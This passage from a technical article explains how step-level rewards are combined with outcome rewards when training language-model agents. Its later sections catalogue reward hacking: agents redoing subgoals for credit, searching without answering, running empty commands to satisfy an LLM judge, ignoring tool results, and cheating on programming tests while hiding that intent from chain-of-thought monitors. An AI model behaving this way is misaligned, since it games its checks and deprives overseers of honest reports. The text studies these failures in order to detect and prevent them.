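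Sun and colleagues want the order because their model also has to explain, with a concrete example, why a proof failed. An example about the values to the left of the search range helps little if the proof hasn't yet shown that the range is inside the list. A shopping agent has no such need. If it selects the size and scent on a body wash page and then switches to a lotion, it violates the order given by both arrows in the lotion graph and $R_{\text{dep}}$ is 0, although the purchase is exactly what the user wanted.

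An order reward makes more sense when acting out of order is itself the fault. In the hotel task from ThinkingBox, the agent needed a manager's approval before changing the booking. A gate that checks only whether both conditions hold would give full credit even if the agent changed the booking first and asked for approval afterwards. An order reward would withhold credit for the late request.

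## Combining step rewards with the final result

An agent trained on step rewards alone may learn to make progress without ever finishing. In the earlier comparison of two shopping methods, the one that never succeeded averaged 0.75, while the one that succeeded half the time averaged 0.5. Adding a reward of $B$ for a correct purchase raises the second method's average to $0.5 + 0.5B$, which exceeds 0.75 whenever $B$ is above 0.5.

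Training rarely uses such totals directly. It compares rewards within a group and rescales them, so the effect of step rewards depends on both their size and when they enter the calculation.

### Separate channels

For household, shopping and search tasks, DARS builds on GiGPO, which adds a score for each action to the advantage of the whole attempt. Chen and colleagues leave the attempt's advantage alone and put the graph rewards into the other part:

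$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \omega A^S(a_t), \qquad R^S_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\, \tilde{r}_k$$

$A^E$ compares the final results of whole attempts, as GRPO does. To compute $A^S$, the program adds up the graph rewards $\tilde{r}_k$ from step $t$ onward, discounted by $\gamma$, and standardizes the sum $R^S_t$ among actions taken from the same state. The weight $\omega$ sets how much $A^S$ counts. If the final result is all-or-nothing, a successful attempt always gets a higher $A^E$ than a failed one, however much progress the failed attempt made.

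Suppose all eight attempts at the lotion task fail, and three of them reach the same page of search results. One agent opens a $12 lotion, selects the right size but buys the wrong scent. Another buys the same lotion without selecting anything, and the third buys a $9 body wash. Without discounting or clipping, their graph rewards from that page onward total 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. $A^E$ is zero for all three, but their clicks on the results page get step scores of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so training still favors opening the lotion over the body wash.

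If a state occurs only once, its step score is zero and the graph has no effect there. Keeping step rewards separate from the final reward also doesn't guarantee good behavior. When Chen and colleagues trained an agent to answer factual questions, graph credit alone eventually made it search repeatedly without answering. Using only the extra reward terms for committing to an answer made it stop searching. Only the combination did better than GiGPO.

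### A weighted sum

For training methods that don't compare repeated states, DARS adds the step reward directly to the advantage:

$$A_\ell = A^{\text{global}}_\ell + \eta\, \frac{\tilde{r}_{t(\ell)}}{s_x}$$

Here $\ell$ is a token, $t(\ell)$ is the step it belongs to, $s_x$ is a scale for the group, and $\eta$ is the weight of the step term. Nothing is subtracted from the step reward, so the step term neither rewards nor penalizes a step that changes nothing on the graph.

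In the lotion group with one success in eight, every step of the success had an advantage of +2.65 and every step of a failure had −0.38. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $s_x = 0.25$, these become:

| Graph reward for the step | In the successful attempt | In a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| +0.25 | +3.15 | +0.12 |
| 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| −0.25 | +2.15 | −0.88 |

Training now encourages useful steps in failed attempts, but it still encourages the mistake in the successful one. The mistake's advantage would become negative only with $\eta$ above 2.65. At that weight, a useful step in a failed attempt would have an advantage of about +2.27, nearly as much as an ordinary step in the successful attempt, and the final result would count for much less.

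Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, add the rewards before standardizing them. Each step's reward is

$$o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i$$

where $o$ is the attempt's final reward and $r_1, \ldots, r_m$ are separate verdicts from a judge model that sees the action and what happened next. Because states in settings such as a computer terminal are hard to match, Wang and colleagues compare actions that have the same step number. The combined reward did better than the outcome reward alone, with scores of 0.25 against 0.19 for an agent that calls tools and 0.33 against 0.31 for one that operates a graphical interface, though they tested the latter on its training tasks.

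Comparing steps by number is crude, since step 3 may be a search in one attempt and a purchase in another. With DM-PRM, the agent learned to browse more and buy less because of a similar mixture of actions.

### How centering changes a step's sign

Standardizing rewards starts by subtracting the group's average, which can give a harmless step a negative score or a bad step a positive one. In the table, three agents are on the lotion page and still have to choose the size and scent, while three others have already met all four subgoals. The last column uses a rule from ViStep-RL, explained below.

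| Situation | Action | Graph reward | Standardized | ViStep-RL weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and scent still to choose | Selects the right size | +0.25 | +0.71 | +0.96 |
| | Selects the right scent | +0.25 | +0.71 | +0.96 |
| | Reads the description | 0 | −1.41 | 0 |
| All four subgoals met | Switches from lavender to vanilla | −0.25 | +1.41 | −0.25 |
| | Returns to the results | −0.50 | −0.71 | −0.96 |
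| | Returns to the results | −0.50 | −0.71 | −0.96 |

Reading the description did no harm, but standardizing makes that step less likely. Switching to the wrong scent becomes more likely because the other two agents did worse.

Centering is justified because subtracting an average that depends only on the state leaves the expected update unchanged and usually makes the update less noisy. Over many attempts, an agent that sometimes tries the right action will learn to prefer it. With three or eight attempts, however, the group may not include the right action. Groups also often mix states that only look alike, and dividing by the standard deviation gives each group a different scale.

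For these reasons, a guarantee about the raw rewards may not hold for the numbers used in training. Unclipped graph rewards, for example, sum to zero around a loop, so an agent gains nothing by repeating one. But suppose three agents all leave the lotion page and lose their selections. Each gets −0.50, and because the rewards are equal, their standardized scores are all zero. Back on the lotion page, one agent selects the size again for +0.25 while the others do something worth 0. Its standardized score is +1.41. If training compares only immediate rewards, it encourages selecting the size again without discouraging the move that lost the selections.

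### A rule for the sign

ViStep-RL lets the group comparison change the size of an update but not its direction. Chen and colleagues compute the weight of each action as

$$A_t = s_t\,[s_t u_t]_+ + g(r_t), \qquad g(r) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{clip}(20r, -1, 1)$$

Here $r_t$ is the action's own reward, and $s_t$ is its sign (+1, −1 or 0). The standardized reward $u_t$ is computed by comparing actions at a similar stage of the same task, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

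For the switch to vanilla, $r_t$ is −0.25 and $u_t$ is +1.41. Their signs disagree, so the first term is zero and the weight is the −0.25 from $g$. For the return to the results, both are negative, so the comparison in the first term adds −0.71 to the −0.25 from $g$. In general, $g$ has the same sign as the step reward, and the first term is either zero or has that sign too, so a failed action never gets a positive weight. The $g$ term also provides feedback when an action has nothing to be compared with.

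The rule guarantees the direction of each update, but it does not make the weights in a loop cancel. Leaving the lotion loses two subgoals in one step, for which $g$ gives −0.25. Selecting the size and scent again takes two steps, and $g$ gives +0.25 for each, so the weights add up to +0.25 before any comparison.

A more practical limitation is that $A_t$ depends only on the immediate reward. In the lotion graph, the first search earns 0 and so gets a weight of 0, although the agent could not have found the product without it. In DARS, the sum $R^S_t$ includes later rewards, so the search can get credit for what follows. ViStep-RL also has no separate advantage for the final result. A correct answer earns credit as one subgoal, and that credit doesn't reach earlier actions. This is less of a problem than for an untrained agent, because the ViStep-RL agents had already learned from example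 attempts.

### Paying for steps only after success

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a model to judge which of two long answers is better. The model can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature before deciding, and they wanted it to choose the right source without searching for its own sake. Their reward is

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \text{sign}(R_{\text{EM}}) \cdot \lambda \cdot R_{\text{tool}}$$

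$R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 if the final judgment is right and 0 if it is wrong. $R_{\text{tool}}$ rewards an appropriate choice of tool, and its weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. A right judgment earns 1.5 with the right tool and 1 without it. A wrong judgment earns 0, regardless of what the model searched for.

Hu and colleagues tested three changes to this reward:

- With no reward for tools, the model searched lazily. It mostly judged from memory, wrote shorter responses and became less accurate.
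- With a tool reward that didn't depend on the judgment, it searched too much, both in training and in testing.
- Doubling $\lambda$ made no statistically significant difference.

For this model, the condition mattered more than the exact weight. The condition ensures that no failure outscores a success, but it also removes all credit for partial progress. If all eight lotion attempts fail, they earn zero, just as they would with an outcome reward. That was a smaller problem for Hu and colleagues because a random guess between two answers is right half the time. With their groups of five, guessing alone would produce a group with both right and wrong answers about 94% of the time.

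This design would also add little to the lotion graph. A correct purchase meets all four subgoals, so the incremental rewards total 1 in every success, and granting that total only after success would raise the reward for every success by the same amount. A conditional reward is more useful for behavior that the final check doesn't test, such as consulting the right source before giving an answer.

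### Credit that follows the evidence

VICT keeps the outcome advantage and adds a correction to particular actions. It links each condition in the final check to the actions that changed or revealed something relevant to it. Li and colleagues also link conditions to actions that made a forbidden change or committed the agent to a result, such as buying.

Not every condition matters to a given result, so the program looks for a small set, the core, that does:

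1. If an attempt did better than its group, the program looks for conditions whose removal would lower the score. If it did worse, the program looks for conditions whose repair would raise it. It edits the recorded list of conditions and recomputes the score, so this requires no new attempts.
2. It adds conditions until the change in score is at least half the gap between the attempt's score and the group average, then drops any condition it doesn't need.
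3. It measures how much each remaining condition contributes, standardizes that value within the group, and divides it among the linked actions.

The result is

$$A^{\text{VICT}}_{i,t} = \sum_{j \in C_i} \hat{\delta}_{i,j}\,\frac{\omega_{i,t,j}}{Z_{i,j}}, \qquad A^{\text{final}}_{i,t} = A^{\text{base}}_i + \lambda\,\text{clip}(A^{\text{VICT}}_{i,t}, -c, c)$$

$C_i$ is the core for attempt $i$, and $\hat{\delta}_{i,j}$ is the standardized contribution of condition $j$. The link between action $t$ and condition $j$ has weight $\omega_{i,t,j}$, and $Z_{i,j}$ is the total weight of all links to that condition. An action with no links gets no correction. The clipping limit $c$ is based on the size of the outcome advantages in the group, which keeps a single correction from outweighing the result.

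Suppose an agent buys a body wash with the right size, scent and price but the wrong product type, and one other attempt in the group of eight succeeds. The agent's score is 0 and the group average is 0.125, so the core must account for a change of at least 0.0625. Fixing the product type would raise the score from 0 to 1, so the type alone is enough. The correction goes to the clicks that opened and bought the body wash, while every other step keeps its value of −0.38.

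Li and colleagues describe the positive credit for the color and size clicks in their T-shirt example as schematic. The formulas seem to exclude conditions that are already met from a failed attempt's core, so those clicks might get no correction.

VICT leaves the outcome advantage unchanged when the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, for example when no suitable core exists or no action has a link to the condition. In WebShop training, about 57% of attempts and only about 15% of actions received any correction. VICT also makes no correction when an attempt's outcome advantage is zero, so it provides no signal for a group in which every attempt gets the same score, even though its conditions could show which attempt got furthest.

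A link shows that an action affected or revealed something relevant, but the action may not have caused the result. The links still seem to matter, because most of the improvement over GRPO disappeared when Li and colleagues shuffled them among actions while keeping the number of corrected actions the same.

### Keeping step rewards out of the final update

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, were concerned that inaccurate step rewards would pull training away from the real goal. When they trained a WebShop agent only on learned step rewards, its average step reward kept rising, but its success rate rose and then fell. Their method uses step rewards to find useful attempts and outcome rewards to learn from them:

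1. Starting from the current agent, train a temporary copy on step rewards for three updates.
2. Let the copy attempt tasks, and replace the step rewards for those attempts with their final results.
3. Return to the original agent and train it for three updates on outcome rewards, using a mixture of its own attempts and the copy's most successful ones.
4. Repeat from the updated agent.

The objective in the third step is

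$$J_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{on}} + \alpha\,J_{\text{off}}$$

$J_{\text{on}}$ comes from the agent's own attempts and $J_{\text{off}}$ from the copy's. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1/8 because too many attempts from a different model can make training unstable. They also adjust the limit on how far each update may move the agent, since the copy may have been much more or less likely than the agent to take the same action.

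With GRPO as the underlying method, RSPO raised a small model's success rate on WebShop from 65.1% to 70.6%. RSPO also trains the temporary copy, which isn't included in the count of updates. This extra computing doesn't seem to explain the gain, because when Liu and colleagues trained the copy on outcome rewards instead, success was 64.1%, no better than ordinary GRPO. This suggests that the step rewards helped by producing different attempts. The evidence is modest, since results varied by four to six points across three training runs.

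The choice of attempts mattered much more. When the researchers drew the copy's attempts at random, success fell to 12.8%. They attribute this drop to the many failures early in training.

RSPO took its step rewards from a learned model, but a subgoal graph could supply them instead. A misplaced arrow in the graph could waste attempts but could not directly reward the final agent for the wrong thing. However, a useful step in a failed attempt earns no credit of its own. If the graph leads the copy to the right lotion but never to a correct purchase, every reward becomes zero when the final results replace the step rewards.

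## How step rewards distort behaviour

Language-model agents can collect step rewards without getting closer to the goal, because a step reward is only a substitute for what the designer wants. Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem in 1998 with a bicycle they trained, which learned to ride in circles. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a higher reward tends to go with better work early in training. Later the agent usually drifts into behavior that the designer never considered, and the reward can keep rising while the work gets worse.

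The success rate on tasks outside the training set is usually the best available measure of how well the agent does its work. Many of the warning signs below come from comparing that rate with the step reward.

### Earning the same credit again

While developing DARS, Chen and colleagues compared three versions of a reward for a household agent that reached milestones in a simulator. When only progress counted, the number of rewarded events per episode rose from 8.6 in the first half of training to 17.3 in the second, while the success rate fell from 17% to 14%. The hot potato task has four subgoals, so an agent that collects 17 rewards in an episode is probably undoing and redoing its own work. When only setbacks counted, the agent made little progress and its success rate stayed near 3%. Counting both progress and setbacks avoided both problems.

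The incremental reward described earlier remedies this by taking back credit when the agent loses a subgoal. The cap on step rewards in DARS reopens a small loophole of this kind, but across 57,600 training attempts, the share that broke and repaired a subgoal never exceeded 2.3% in any stretch of training.

### Overdoing the rewarded steps

An agent can also take one kind of useful step so often that it neglects the rest of the task, even if it never repeats a step exactly. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, observed this in agents that edit movie trailers. The agent receives footage and a written brief. It can look at frames, measure sound and run commands, and it must save its edit before it reaches 100 turns or its limit on text length.

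The researchers built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and kept 81 tasks from six of the films for testing. The tasks cover four stages of editing: selecting shots, ordering them, trimming them, and a "Fine Cut," in which the agent adds dialogue, music and transitions and renders the result. The untrained model takes 87 turns on average for Fine Cut, compared with 15 to 22 for the other stages.

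They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates with groups of eight attempts. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every turn. A turn earned +1 for new and relevant information, a verified correction or an edit that advanced the task. Routine file operations earned 0, and errors or needless repetition earned −1. The program averaged three such judgments, standardized the result among turns with the same number in the other attempts, and added it to the advantage for the final result:

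$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\, A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

Here $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the advantage of attempt $i$ as a whole, $A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$ is the standardized score of its turn $t$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the step scores. One version kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 throughout. Another started at 0.5 and faded to zero between updates 20 and 30. The table gives the results on the test tasks, where scores run from 0 to 1:

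| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Attempts cut off by a limit | Turns per attempt | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% | 41.7 | 61.4 |
| Final result only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 45.1 | 52.2 |
| Step scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 82.4 | 165.8 |
| Step scores, faded to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 56.9 | 99.5 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent kept gathering evidence and often hit a limit before it saved an edit, in which case it earned nothing. In shot selection it scored 0.482, well below the untrained model's 0.657. Selecting every shot would have scored 0.478.

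The scoring rules may be one cause, although Zhao and colleagues did not test this. Suppose that at turn 20, seven of eight attempts look at new footage and earn +1, while the eighth saves its finished edit, which the judge treats as a routine file operation worth 0. The average is 0.875 and the standard deviation, dividing by seven, is 0.354. After normalisation, saving the edit gets −2.47 and looking at more footage gets +0.35. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the attempt that finished loses 1.24 on the step that completed the task, and it needs a large advantage from its final result to offset that loss. DM-PRM's shopping agent learned to browse more and buy less for a similar reason.

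### Fading the step reward

The faded version followed a cubic curve. For update $u$ between 20 and 30,

$$\lambda(u) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

so the weight was already down to 0.0625 at update 25. From update 30 onward the agent trained on the final result alone.

The agent kept some of what it had learned from the step scores. It looked at about 130 images per attempt, compared with 84 for the agent trained only on final results, and it wrote longer reasoning and more often reconsidered an earlier decision in writing. It still finished within the limits in about 94% of attempts. It also used more turns than the outcome-trained agent and scored higher, so longer attempts are not necessarily a bad sign.

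Nearly all of its gain came from Fine Cut. On the other three kinds of task, it averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Fine Cut attempts mix good and bad turns more evenly. In the untrained model's Fine Cut attempts, the judge marked 16.7% of turns positive and 35.8% negative. On the other tasks, it marked 43–55% positive and 9–12% negative. Giving every turn in an attempt the same advantage works well enough when most of the turns are good, but it is crude when the attempt is mixed. On Fine Cut, even the fixed weight did better than outcome training.

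The evidence for fading is promising but limited. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once. The faded run continued from the fixed run's checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) at update 20, and they chose the fading period after seeing where the fixed run went wrong. Someone starting on a new task would not know when to fade the rewards. The Fine Cut score also comes entirely from a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A different model scored the steps, but the two could still share some biases.

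The researchers also tried dense feedback without rewards, by training the agent to imitate a frozen copy of itself that had extra information. When the copy was given the reference answers, the agent scored 0.277, about the same as before training. When the copy was instead given a suggestion for each turn, the agent's score dropped to 0.044. Its reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59, and it finished 35% of attempts without looking at any images. More detailed feedback can evidently distort an agent's behaviour even without a reward to exploit.

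### Progress without finishing

The trailer agents had a final reward that counteracted the step rewards, but in DARS that effect can disappear. When a question needs two facts, the answer is the third subgoal, so an agent that has found both facts holds two-thirds of the potential without answering and loses nothing by searching again.

Chen and colleagues added commitment terms to counter this. The agent gets +0.5 on the step where the annotator first marks the answer as met, −0.8 at the end if that never happens, and −0.3 for committing to an answer without support. They then trained agents with each part of the reward alone and tested them on 350 new questions:

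| Step reward | Accuracy (%) | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| None (GiGPO) | 39.5 | Sometimes answered without searching |
| Commitment terms only | 24.6 | Never searched |
| Graph credit only | 36.9 | Later searched three times on every question and never answered |
| Both | 41.6 | Searched, then answered |

The 36.9% comes from the best checkpoint of the graph-only run, at update 80. From update 330 onward, that agent's accuracy on the validation questions was zero.

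The agent could not easily recover, because when no attempt in a group gives an answer, the final result provides no signal and only the graph scores remain, which reward more searching. The commitment terms instead led to too little searching, presumably because answering from memory is the quickest way to earn the bonus.

The benefit of step rewards depends on their scale. When Chen and colleagues halved it, accuracy was 39.7%, no better than GiGPO. The gain from the full reward was only 2.1 points. It appeared in all three sets of repeated evaluations, but these resampled answers without retraining the agent. Training on final results can also distort behaviour. In a later run, the GiGPO agent answered without searching in 31% of cases, while the DARS agent always searched first.

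This failure appears in the logs as a falling share of attempts that end with an answer and a search count that settles at the limit. Rewarding steps only after success, as Hu and colleagues did, would also prevent it, but would eliminate all partial credit.

### Performing for the judge

When a language model decides whether a step made progress, the agent can learn to produce steps that look like progress. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, observed this while training agents to repair software and perform terminal tasks. Their agent first explores the problem and writes a plan with several stages. After the attempt, a language model assigns each step to a stage, and each stage receives a reward of +1 if it met its exit conditions and −1 if it didn't. Programs check some of the conditions, and a language model judges the rest.

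Some conditions require the agent to have made repeated attempts to fix a problem. An agent can appear to meet such a condition by running the same test command several times without changing anything, and the judge may accept the transcript as evidence of persistence.

The researchers responded with programs that look for empty actions, such as consecutive repeats and commands that have no effect. Some of these checks use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. They can lower a step's reward but never raise it, so the agent has nothing to gain by performing for them. If $\alpha$ is +1 for a successful attempt and −1 for a failed one, and $\beta$ is the stage's score, an ordinary step earns $\alpha + 0.5\beta$ after success and $\alpha + 0.2\beta$ after failure. A flagged step earns that amount or −1, whichever is lower:

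| Final result | Stage conditions | Ordinary step | Flagged step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Met | 1.5 | −1 |
| Success | Not met | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failure | Met | −0.8 | −1 |
| Failure | Not met | −1.2 | −1.2 |

An empty command receives its largest penalty in a successful attempt, where outcome training would have reinforced it along with every other step. The stage scores and penalties apply only to groups in which no attempt succeeds or at least 75% do. In other groups, every step gets the final result as its reward, so empty commands incur no penalty and earn no stage credit.

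To measure the effect of the checks, Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 updates with and without them. It solved 56.0% of a standard set of software repairs with the checks and 49.4% without. The untrained model had solved 44.0%, so training without the checks produced less than half the improvement. The agent trained without the checks repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model and made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with them. The useless commands filled its context and made its responses longer. With the checks, the researchers saw almost none of the behavior that the checks cover.

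A list of forbidden patterns covers only the patterns someone thought of. An agent could get past a check for exact repeats by adding a harmless option to its test command each time. A strict check can also penalize honest work, such as rerunning a test after editing the code. For this reason, the judge in the trailer study penalized repetition only if the same command produced the same output in three consecutive turns and there was evidence that the work was redundant.

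### Tool calls whose results go unused

An agent's tool calls can be varied and well-formed but still pointless if it ignores the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking. They found it in research agents rewarded for correctly formatted output and right answers but not for using the text they retrieved. When they trained DeepResearcher, an existing type of agent, with a larger set of tools, it sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens and reads pages. Their explanation is that a tool that earns reward early keeps getting reinforced, while the agent uses the others less and less.

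They tracked this with the entropy of the agent's tool use:

$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

$K$ is the number of tools and $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$. The value is 1 when the agent uses all tools equally and 0 when it uses only one. If the 2.2% of calls not accounted for above went to a single third tool, the entropy would be 0.22. A low value can be harmless when the questions need only one tool, so a steady fall during training on varied questions is more informative than any single value.

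A more direct test is to tamper with the tool results. Ma and colleagues replaced the text a tool returned with the word "content" and left the format intact. In their example, DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next point, while the agent trained with Proof-of-Use marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. Anyone can run this test on a sample of attempts, whatever the training method.

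Proof-of-Use requires the agent to begin each step after a tool call by stating whether the result helped and citing the passages it will use. Three rewards then apply, with equal weight:

- **Citation.** A step earns +1 if the statement is complete and consistent and the cited passages exist, and −1 otherwise. The agent could satisfy this by citing any passage at all.
- **Sensitivity to evidence.** A program swaps the cited passages for irrelevant text and measures the agent's probability of calling the result helpful, before and after. If it drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the reward is 0.6. If it doesn't change, the reward is 0. When the agent has called a result unhelpful, the program inserts a plausible passage instead and rewards a rise.
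- **Answer.** Early in training, this reward mostly reflects how well the cited passages support the answer. Later it mostly reflects whether the answer is right.

The shift in the answer reward depends on the agent's accuracy instead of a fixed schedule. The weight on support is

$$\alpha_s = \sigma\bigl(\kappa(\tau - \bar{c}_s)\bigr)$$

where $\bar{c}_s$ is a running average of accuracy at update $s$, $\tau$ is a threshold, $\kappa$ sets how abrupt the change is, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 10$, for example, the weight is 0.88 when accuracy is 30% and 0.12 when it is 70%. This avoids having to guess the right update in advance, which was the awkward part of fading in the trailer study. The other two rewards keep their full weight throughout.

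Given the same tools, the Proof-of-Use agent answered 67.2% of questions correctly on one set of multi-fact questions and 78.0% on another, as judged by a language model. DeepResearcher reached 61.7% and 67.4%. The difference was larger when Ma and colleagues added an irrelevant tool to a biomedical test. DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9 to 31.8, while the Proof-of-Use agent's fell from 45.6 to 43.9. The Proof-of-Use agent had the advantage of first learning from example solutions written by GPT-5, but these don't explain the gain by themselves, because an agent trained on them alone did much worse than either. Removing the reward for supported answers made training unstable. No experiment removed the citation reward, so its contribution is unknown.

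The evidence swap tests what the agent declares about a result, but an agent might learn to change its declaration while still answering from memory. A useful further check is whether the final answer also changes, which Chen and colleagues tested when they corrupted the notes of their ViStep-RL agents.

### Hiding the shortcut

The failures described so far are all visible in the agent's actions. Most agents also write out their reasoning before they act, and an agent about to take a shortcut often says so there. This makes the reasoning useful to read, but developers may also be tempted to penalize the agent for what it writes.

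In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied an agent that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for instance by making the program exit before the tests could fail. A monitor model that read the agent's reasoning caught much more of this cheating than one that saw only its actions. The researchers then made the first monitor's verdict part of the agent's reward. With enough of this training, the agent still cheated but no longer wrote about its intention to, which made the monitor much less useful.

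Google found the same effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. The figures, published in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), come from a small run that was not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%. But solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the terms stayed about as frequent as before, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

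Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently, and the total grew by the same 26%. By the end it would take 126, 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but anyone judging by the vocabulary would have reported a large improvement.

How easily a model learns to do this may depend on how well it can control its written reasoning. Cheng notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) that Gemini models score higher than OpenAI's on a test of this ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest scorers, came out before the test existed.

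Process supervision should score an agent's actions and leave its written thoughts out of the score. An agent that loses reward for writing "I'll skip the approval" can leave out the sentence and still change a hotel booking without approval. If it loses reward for the unapproved change itself, it has to stop making the change or find a way to get it past the checker. Zhao and colleagues followed this principle in the trailer study by removing the agent's reasoning from the judge's input.

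Rewards for actions are never fully separate from rewards for reasoning. In most of these methods, all the tokens in a step share one advantage, so rewarding an action also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. But the score doesn't depend on how the reasoning is worded, which is what matters. Proof-of-Use is a borderline case because it scores a statement inside the reasoning. This seems less risky than penalising an admission, because the agent gains by responding to the evidence and gains nothing by not mentioning it. However, nobody has tested whether scoring that statement makes the rest of the reasoning less candid.

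### What to plot and when to stop

Most of these failures are visible in numbers that a training program can record cheaply:

| Plot during training | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Step reward and success on new tasks | The first rises while the second falls | The agent is exploiting the step reward |
| Share of attempts that end at a limit | Rising | Rewarded steps are crowding out the finish |
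| Share of attempts that give an answer or make a purchase | Falling | Progress without finishing |
| Rewarded events per attempt | More than the graph has subgoals | The agent is earning the same credit again |
| Average score for each kind of step | Final actions score below searches | The comparison discourages finishing |
| Repeated and empty commands | Rising | Performing for the judge |
| Entropy of tool use | Steady fall on varied tasks | Results may be going unused |
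| Share of detected shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention | Rising | Something is penalizing the reasoning |

The last row requires detecting shortcuts from actions alone. Counting suspicious words in the reasoning would have given Google the wrong answer.

Small changes in the success rate mean little. If an agent solves 40% of 350 test questions, the standard error is about 2.6 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such results is about 3.7. A three-point drop could easily be chance, but a ten-point drop almost certainly isn't. With 81 tasks and one attempt at each, both errors roughly double. A fall that continues over several evaluations is better evidence of a real decline than one bad result.

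Saving checkpoints often lets the designer salvage part of a bad run. When the step reward and the success rate clearly diverge, the designer can return to the last good checkpoint, fade the step reward and continue training on the final result. The faded run in the trailer study did essentially this. In the graph-only search run, the designer would have had about 250 updates to notice the problem, since accuracy peaked at update 80 and the agent had stopped answering altogether by update 330.

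Fading the step reward too early is also a problem, because the final result may not yet provide a signal. For pass-or-fail tasks, the coverage formula gives a rough guide. At a success rate of 5%, most groups of eight would provide no signal without the step reward, but at 20% the final result can probably replace it. No study has tested this rule, but the shift in Proof-of-Use works on a similar principle.

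Some problems should be fixed before training continues. If the judge sees the agent's reasoning, or if most attempts end at a limit, further updates will only strengthen the distorted behaviour. Plots show only the quantities someone chose to measure, so a few attempts are worth reading at every evaluation, starting with the failed ones that earned the most step reward.

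## Testing whether the graph helped

An agent trained with a subgoal graph may beat one trained without it for reasons unrelated to the graph. The first agent may have trained for longer, or any kind of step reward might have worked just as well. An evaluation therefore needs to test separately whether step rewards beat an outcome reward, whether a graph beats other step rewards, and whether the right graph beats a wrong one.

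### The controls

Each question needs a control, which is a second training run that differs from the first in only one respect.

| Control | What stays the same | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | Starting model, tasks and training budget | No step rewards | Whether step rewards help |
| Collapsed score | Graph and annotations | One score for the whole attempt | Whether credit needs to go to individual steps |
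| Checklist | Subgoals and annotations | No arrows | Whether dependencies add anything |
| Chain | Subgoals and annotations | Every subgoal depends on the one before | Whether independent branches matter |
| Random graph | Subgoals and number of arrows | Arrows join the wrong subgoals | Whether the arrows need to be right |
| Shuffled credit | Amount of credit | Credit goes to other steps | Whether the right steps get the credit |

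Two runs with the same number of updates may not have equal budgets, because annotation takes time that could be used for more attempts in the outcome-only run. The outcome-only run should also be a strong baseline, since Pu and colleagues topped the AppWorld leaderboard with outcome rewards alone.

A random graph used as a control should give each subgoal as many prerequisites as it has in the real graph. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) recovered the dependencies between steps in recorded attempts and used them to predict which attempts would fail. In a preregistered test, the real dependencies did not predict failure detectably better than fake ones that linked each step to the same number of wrong steps. *GraphOPD* (2026) applies the same idea to credit. It gives more weight to steps that are central in a dependency graph, and its control shuffles those weights among the steps, which keeps the weighting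 just as uneven.

### DARS on household tasks

Chen and colleagues trained GiGPO and DARS on ALFWorld with the same script for 500 updates, then tested both on 128 unseen games. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DARS solved 96.9% and GiGPO 86.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DARS solved 98.6% and GiGPO 98.1%. That half-point difference is less than one game in 128, but GiGPO failed only two or three games, so DARS had little room to improve on it.

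The ten-point difference for the small model depends on when training stops:

| Update | GiGPO (%) | DARS (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.7 | 77.9 | +10.2 |
| 150 | 86.5 | 91.6 | +5.1 |
| 200 | 90.2 | 91.0 | +0.8 |
| 300 | 84.6 | 90.1 | +5.5 |
| 400 | 86.3 | 93.4 | +7.1 |
| 500 | 86.9 | 96.9 | +10.0 |

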